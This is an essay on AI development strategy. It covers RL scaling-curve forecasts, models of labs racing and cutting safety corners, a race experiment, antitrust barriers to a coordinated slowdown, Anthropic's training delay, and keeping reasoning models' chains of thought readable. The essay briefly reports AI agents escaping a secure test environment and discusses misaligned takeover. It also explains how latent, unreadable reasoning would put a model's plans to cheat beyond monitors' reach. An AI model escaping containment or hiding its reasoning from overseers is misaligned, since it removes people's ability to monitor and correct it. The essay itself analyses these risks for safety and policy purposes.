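With such curves, a method that is slower at first may be the only one that can reach the target. Suppose two methods start at 20 percent and *k* is 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 percent and gets halfway from its starting point to that ceiling in 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). The second has a ceiling of 60 percent and gets halfway in 6,000. After 2,000 hours the first method leads by 35 percent to 30. They are level at 10,000 hours, and by 100,000 the second leads by 58 percent to 49, having passed 55 percent, which the first cannot reach with any amount of compute.

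Khatri and colleagues found differences of this kind in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly on mathematics. Letting a model reason for longer slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. If such a minor detail can move the ceiling that far, a low ceiling may result more from poor implementation than from the route itself.

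Their forecasts were accurate over a limited range of compute. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely matched its results up to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that forecasts are highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. It notes that the ceiling usually becomes visible only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which is well outside the twofold range in which these forecasts were reliable.

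Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind got further with agents that learn entirely by playing games, which is closer to the route OpenAI and DeepMind explored in 2016. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), they found that average reward was hard to predict because game designers award points unevenly. They instead compared every pair of agents on the same game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In the survival game Craftax, the rating rose by about 224 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that advantage wins about 78 percent of the time.

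The ratings were predictable up to 100 times the compute of the smaller experiments. But Zheng and colleagues studied only two games, and in Craftax the best model size didn't always grow with compute. They doubt that every environment has a scaling law. They also left out agents that plan with a world model.

### An early attempt to judge a whole route

In 2021, Leo Gao of the research collective EleutherAI used the scaling curve of language models to ask whether such models could lead to transformative AI. Gao reasoned that people write about nearly everything, so a model that predicted text perfectly would need to represent the people and events behind it. Kaplan and colleagues' curve had no floor, so it would approach a loss of zero if it continued forever. But text is never completely predictable, so the curve must break down somewhere, and Gao described two ways this could happen.

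In the weak scenario, the loss stops falling too early or approaches the floor so slowly that nobody can afford to get close. Models keep improving but never reason well enough to transform anything, and developers move on to another approach. In the strong scenario, the loss follows the curve down to the floor at an affordable cost, and the model learns the processes that produce the text. Gao thought there was a fairly good chance that this would take only a few more powers of ten in model size, which would make the first transformative AI a large language model.

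Gao also warned that a large improvement in reasoning might come with only a tiny change in the loss. A model lowers its loss most by learning common patterns such as grammar, and it may then memorise the names of small towns before it learns much logic.

This argument depends on the curve and on Gao's expectation that researchers would quickly get past any obstacle. Gao mentions competition twice, noting that developers were already racing to build larger models and that some people doubted whether a system that only answers questions would be economically competitive, but the conclusion doesn't depend on either point. Gao also didn't compare language models with another route, so the strong scenario would show that they are good enough, but not that they are the quickest.

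The weak scenario looks much less likely now than it did in 2021. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent achievements a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. This doesn't confirm the strong scenario, because developers didn't produce such results by lowering the loss alone. Gao had allowed for that, writing that a training goal that gave more weight to logical coherence would overturn the argument and bring highly intelligent language models sooner. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has done something similar.

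### What the curves leave out

A model's loss can be a poor guide to its ability even when researchers measure the loss perfectly. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, the largest version of the Funnel Transformer architecture and the second-largest ordinary transformer both had a loss of 1.61. But after further training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0 and the ordinary transformer scored 78.3. Nobody knows what loss a model would need to automate research, or whether two different architectures would need the same loss.

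More distant routes are even harder to compare because their losses measure different things. A language model's loss measures error in predicting tokens, while a world model's measures error in predicting pixels or, in a JEPA, the system's own representations of a scene. Researchers have begun to fit scaling curves for world models, for example in a 2025 study by Tim Pearce and colleagues that *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) cites. But even accurate curves for both kinds of model wouldn't show which will be able to run a laboratory first.

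Two language models can be hard to compare as well. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) fitted a curve to spiking networks, the type that includes SpikingBrain. The curve predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run of 10^20 FLOPs, ten times the compute of the largest run used to fit it, and the actual loss was 2.76. Wang and colleagues' curve for an ordinary next-word model gives about 2.38 at the same compute. The spiking network looks worse, but the difference could partly come from the text each group used and how they tokenized it. The accurate forecast shows that the spiking route is predictable, but not whether it is competitive.

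Some routes have no scaling curve. Nobody can build a series of small human brain emulations and extrapolate from the results, and nobody can measure a method that hasn't been invented. Forecasters therefore learn most from scaling curves about the routes that already have the most money and researchers.

A new idea can also make a good scaling curve obsolete. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, or about 20 months of growth at the recent rate. No pre-training curve could have predicted that. The scaling evidence is thinnest for reinforcement learning on written reasoning, which Forethought thinks was probably the largest single advance of recent years. Forethought knows of no clean measurement of how the benefit depends on compute.

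Publishing a scaling curve can also influence which routes get funded. Once OpenAI had shown how predictably language models improve with size, investors and rivals had a reason to fund them that they lacked for routes with no curve. A company can justify a billion-dollar training run more easily if it can forecast the result. This favours predictable routes, which may not be the fastest. It also makes the forecast look better afterwards, because the forecast itself attracted funding to that route.

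### A study that would test the efficiency claim

No study so far has compared very different routes using the same compute, tuning effort and tasks. Such a study could test whether language models are the fastest of the routes researchers know how to build. It might compare a standard language model, a diffusion model, a spiking network and an agent that plans with a world model.

Comparing the routes requires tasks that systems from every route can attempt, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar simulation, repairing a program or choosing the next experiment in a simulated laboratory. Zheng and colleagues' Elo method would suit this well because it requires only a record of which system did better on each task, not the systems' loss values. The organisers should keep the tasks secret until the end and include some that involve little language, or the choice of tasks could decide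 the winner.

Matching compute across designs is difficult. Wang and colleagues counted each design's arithmetic in detail because the usual shortcut omits operations whose share of the work varies between designs. A study that matches compute should also count what was used to train any model that a system starts from or learns from, such as the transformer that developers converted into SpikingBrain.

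Each team would get the same tuning budget and choose its own settings, since Chen and colleagues found that borrowed settings can hide an advantage. The teams would use five or more training budgets, the largest at least 1,000 times the smallest, and repeat the runs to measure the effect of luck. They would do this once with plentiful data and once with scarce data, because diffusion's ranking depends on how much data is available.

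Before the largest run, every team and some outside forecasters would publish forecasts with a range of uncertainty. The organisers would then train one system of each kind with perhaps 100 times as much compute as the largest earlier run. Publishing the forecasts first would stop the teams from choosing whichever formula happened to fit the result.

If the language model did best at every scale and kept or increased its lead, the efficiency claim would have passed a serious test, at least against these rivals. If another route started behind but closed the gap as forecast, the claim would be in doubt, especially if the projected crossover came at a budget companies expect to reach within a few years. If the forecasts failed, the study would at least show that nobody can yet use small trials to rank these routes, and that companies choosing between them are mostly guessing.

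The experiments would be affordable. Wang and colleagues used about 136,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $540,000 at an assumed $4 an hour. A study ten times as large would cost about $5 million, or half a percent of the $1 billion that AMI Labs raised in 2026. Skilled researchers would be harder to find than the money, since few know how to get the best performance from a spiking network or a world model.

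A single study would still favour language models, because developers have spent years improving them. The organisers could reduce this bias by repeating the study every year and recording how much each route had improved per month of research. In little more than a year, diffusion's compute penalty fell from about 16 times to between 3 and 8 times, depending on the block size. A neglected route that kept improving at that rate while language models improved slowly would be a strong candidate for more funding, even if it did worse in the first study.

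## Whether a slower, safer route can survive a race

Building AI more safely usually takes extra time or money, or means giving up some capability. This loss is called the safety tax. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes what it includes. Developers spend time and money on choosing data, testing systems and studying their effects on society. They may accept worse performance, as when a carmaker limits the speed of a self-driving car, or turn down revenue by refusing to build a product that threatens civil liberties. They may also lose the advantages of being first.

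A developer can incur this tax by slowing down on the common route, for example by delaying a training run, or by switching to a design that is easier to control but takes longer or works less well. The distinction matters to forecasters because slowing down changes when transformative AI arrives, while switching can change what kind of AI it is.

Suppose the fastest route needs two more years. A safer route that takes 10 percent longer would add about ten weeks, so a developer with a three-month lead could take it and still finish first. A route that takes 50 percent longer would add a year, but the leader in Epoch AI's August 2026 ranking was only about seven months ahead of even the eighth-placed company.

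### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would keep. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score,

*c* − *s*,

builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

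Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with risk-taking, so a weak team gains little by cutting corners when μ is large.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

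*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is more than 1. Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or more enmity, and rises when ability matters more.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the runner-up can threaten to drop its precautions and overtake the leader. The leader prevents this by lowering its own safety level to Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is the enmity between teams. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead lowers its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70 percent risk of disaster.

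The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

AI companies are closest to the last column, because anyone can look up roughly how their released models compare. Hiding the test results would not clearly help, since outsiders also need them to judge whether a model is dangerous.

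In all three columns the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions, so the teams give up safety without changing the result. The same team would still win under a rule that forced all of them to be careful, although no team would follow the rule alone.

The model mainly describes slowing down on one route, since each team decides only how careful to be. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring technological paths where taking risks gains a team little, which in the model means a larger μ. This advice is for whoever funds the field, because a single team can't change μ for its rivals.

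Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out smaller accidents, which can drive away a company's customers and staff long before any disaster and so give the company another reason to be careful.

### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's previous choice and progress. Each round also paid a small amount:

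| Player's choice | If the rival chose Safe | If the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had at least five rounds and an expected length of nine. Whoever got furthest won 100, and players who tied split the prize, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything from the task. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

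Over nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same earns 59. A player who always chooses Unsafe can expect 109 if the maximum risk is 10 percent, but only 12 if it is 90 percent. But choosing Unsafe just once is enough to win, and a player who does so can expect about 99 even in the 90 percent treatment. A little corner-cutting therefore earns more than none at every level of risk, at least until the rival responds.

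Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The findings about rivalry come from later, exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. When the race was level and the player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds by 80 to 90 percent. Position had a smaller effect. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. Being one step behind would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent, if it would have been 50 percent in a level race.

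The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded each player's first choice (*p* = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates lean slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. There is stronger evidence that players respond to a rival's risk-taking.

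Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. The players risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI company can also harm people outside the race, which gives it less reason to be careful than the players had. But companies also have to worry about regulators and their reputations, and they make large decisions over months, which could make them more careful. The experiment makes it more plausible that one company's shortcuts encourage another's, but provides little evidence about how often this happens.

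### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

The usual case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that its owner could dominate everyone else, that who owns it matters greatly, and that somebody else is racing. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, illustrates the resulting prisoner's dilemma with example payoffs. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0.

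Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this ignores the danger to the winner. They think racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a war that one country starts to stop another from getting AGI. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −10 to both sides, and has a 30 percent chance of happening if one side races and a 40 percent chance if both do. The expected payoffs become:

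| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −3 |
| Race | −0.2 | −2.8 |

Now each side does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and slightly better by racing if it expects the other to race. With these payoffs, racing while the other holds back stops being worthwhile once it adds more than about a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of that risk, which nobody can measure directly.

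Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of situation a trust dilemma and argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its nuclear-armed rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also be a mortal danger to the country that built it if that country lost control. Even if the government kept control, whoever ran the project would gain enough power at home to threaten democracy.

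They propose an agreement that both sides can verify. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when the companies closest to superintelligence sell versions of the same models to the public. Their argument also applies only to a technology that gives a sudden and decisive advantage. If transformative AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, rivals have less reason to attack, but also less reason to fear losing the race.

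The assumption that someone else is racing may also be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warns the United States against provoking a race.

Another argument for racing rests on the belief that one's own team is the most careful. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) attributes this reasoning to Anthropic. If the company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and a 60 percent chance in anyone else's, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. In a 2023 article for Time, the AI researcher Katja Grace compared this to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person sprints because somebody else might sprint less carefully. The reasoning is sound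 if a rival will certainly run, but it is dangerous when several people each believe they are the careful one, because each then gives the others a reason to run.

Askell and colleagues look at companies rather than countries and are more hopeful. They argue that rivals are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and would all suffer if everyone cheated. AI companies meet some of these conditions, though trust is probably the weakest. Rivals matched o1-preview within months, so a company that gets ahead by cheating may not keep its lead for long.

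The safety tax can also be lower than it looks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, but the mechanism is reasonable, since good researchers are scarce. It should work best for practices that researchers care about and that take little time or money, and it is less likely to persuade a competitor to accept a year's delay.

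### What a delay achieves

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

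The delay is a real departure from the fastest pace. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. That is possible, but *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, which it would have little reason to do if it were only presenting its normal schedule as a delay.

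The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run, and its other research continued.

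A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results for superintelligence, which a 14-day wait would delay by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

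The leading models have recently been improving by about 1.6 points every six weeks on Epoch AI's index, less than the uncertainty in most models' scores. Anthropic could therefore accept this delay without falling far behind. In Armstrong's model, a leader also has more room for safety than the companies chasing it. But Anthropic is still following the same route as its competitors, so the delay is not evidence that a different, slower route could survive.

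A developer may also stop because something has gone wrong. The page carrying Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also had a September headline about OpenAI pausing training for a second time after its AI agents again escaped a secure test environment. Competition evidently doesn't stop companies from pausing when they can already see the danger.

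### The legal obstacle to slowing down together

Companies would lose less by slowing down if their rivals did the same. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

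Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had violated the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

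The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. If they are right about the law, a company may slow down alone but may not agree with its rivals to slow down together, which would set it back less. The court has not settled this, but the prospect of triple damages could discourage companies from making such an agreement.

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, although many would welcome guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that companies asking for both regulation and exemptions are sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", which implies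 that the companies want protection from newcomers (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Legislation would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law don't need to agree with one another. It would also come closest to the rule in Armstrong's model that makes every team take precautions without changing who wins. But a national law would still leave foreign rivals free to go faster. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement.

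### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists technologies that people restrained despite their apparent value. AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, has since collected more examples. These cases contradict the idea that somebody always builds whatever is useful, but most of them only partly resemble AI.

| Technology | What happened | How well it fits AI |
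|---|---|---|
| Vaccines against group A strep | US regulators blocked human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year | Poorly, because a country that went ahead would have gained better health but no power over its rivals |
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it, and nobody is known to have cloned a person | Poorly, because few people want it |
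| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Opposition stopped even small outdoor experiments | Partly, because one country could affect everyone, but being first brings little advantage |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules after a conference in 1975 | Fairly well as a case of slowing down on the same route, though the field was small and mostly academic |
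| Biological weapons | Most countries renounced them in a treaty of 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme | Well as a case of military rivalry, and a warning about agreements that nobody can check |

Competitive pressure was weak in the first three cases, so they don't count against Dafoe's theory. Tokugawa Japan gave up a technology that did help in war, but only until foreign warships arrived. AI already earns large revenues and has military uses, so restraint should be harder to maintain than it was for cloning.

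Grace's argument is stronger if AI is as dangerous as many of its developers say. A technology that is likely to kill its owner offers no competitive advantage, and a well-informed country would avoid it out of self-interest. The biological weapons case partly supports this, because governments found it easier to renounce a weapon that could infect their own troops. But those governments agreed on what the weapon did, whereas experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

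### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers must also choose between designs, even if they never pause. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps mostly in ordinary language, so a person or another AI system can read them and may notice a mistake or a plan to cheat. A network could instead pass on its intermediate results as lists of numbers. It might then reason more efficiently, because it wouldn't have to turn each step into words, but nobody could simply read what it was doing.

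In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) at Meta tried this with a small model and found that the unreadable form was better for some tasks but not others. On a logic test that required planning, the model got 97 percent of the answers right, compared with 77.5 percent for a version that reasoned in words, and used less than a third as many steps. On school mathematics it got 34 percent right, compared with 43 percent for the version that reasoned in words.

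Several developers have publicly supported keeping their models' reasoning readable. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it said it would not train the model's raw reasoning to comply with its policies, because it wanted an unaltered record to monitor. In the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations asked developers to consider how their design choices affect readability. The request doesn't bind any company. The researchers also warned that the opportunity to monitor written reasoning could disappear, and that such monitoring is imperfect even now.

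DeepSeek's R1 model tended to mix languages while it reasoned, so the company rewarded it for sticking to one. DeepSeek reported that this made the model slightly less capable but its reasoning easier for people to read. The company did this for users' convenience rather than for safety, but the case shows that a company in a close race may accept a small loss in capability for the sake of readability.

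How long companies keep their models' reasoning readable will probably depend on how much extra compute it takes. The largest training budgets grow about fourfold a year, so if readable reasoning needed 10 percent more compute for the same results, it would set a developer back by about 25 days. If it needed twice as much compute, the setback would be six months, which is longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies. A developer could accept a 25-day delay without any agreement, but to accept a six-month delay it would need a large lead or a rule that also applied to its rivals.

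The move to unreadable reasoning may also be gradual. If GPT-6 Astra is looped, as Latent Space believes, it already does some extra computation between words. It would still write out the rest of its reasoning, so a rule would have to specify how much hidden computation is too much. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit evaluators with employee-like access, who could check compliance by inspecting the model's design.
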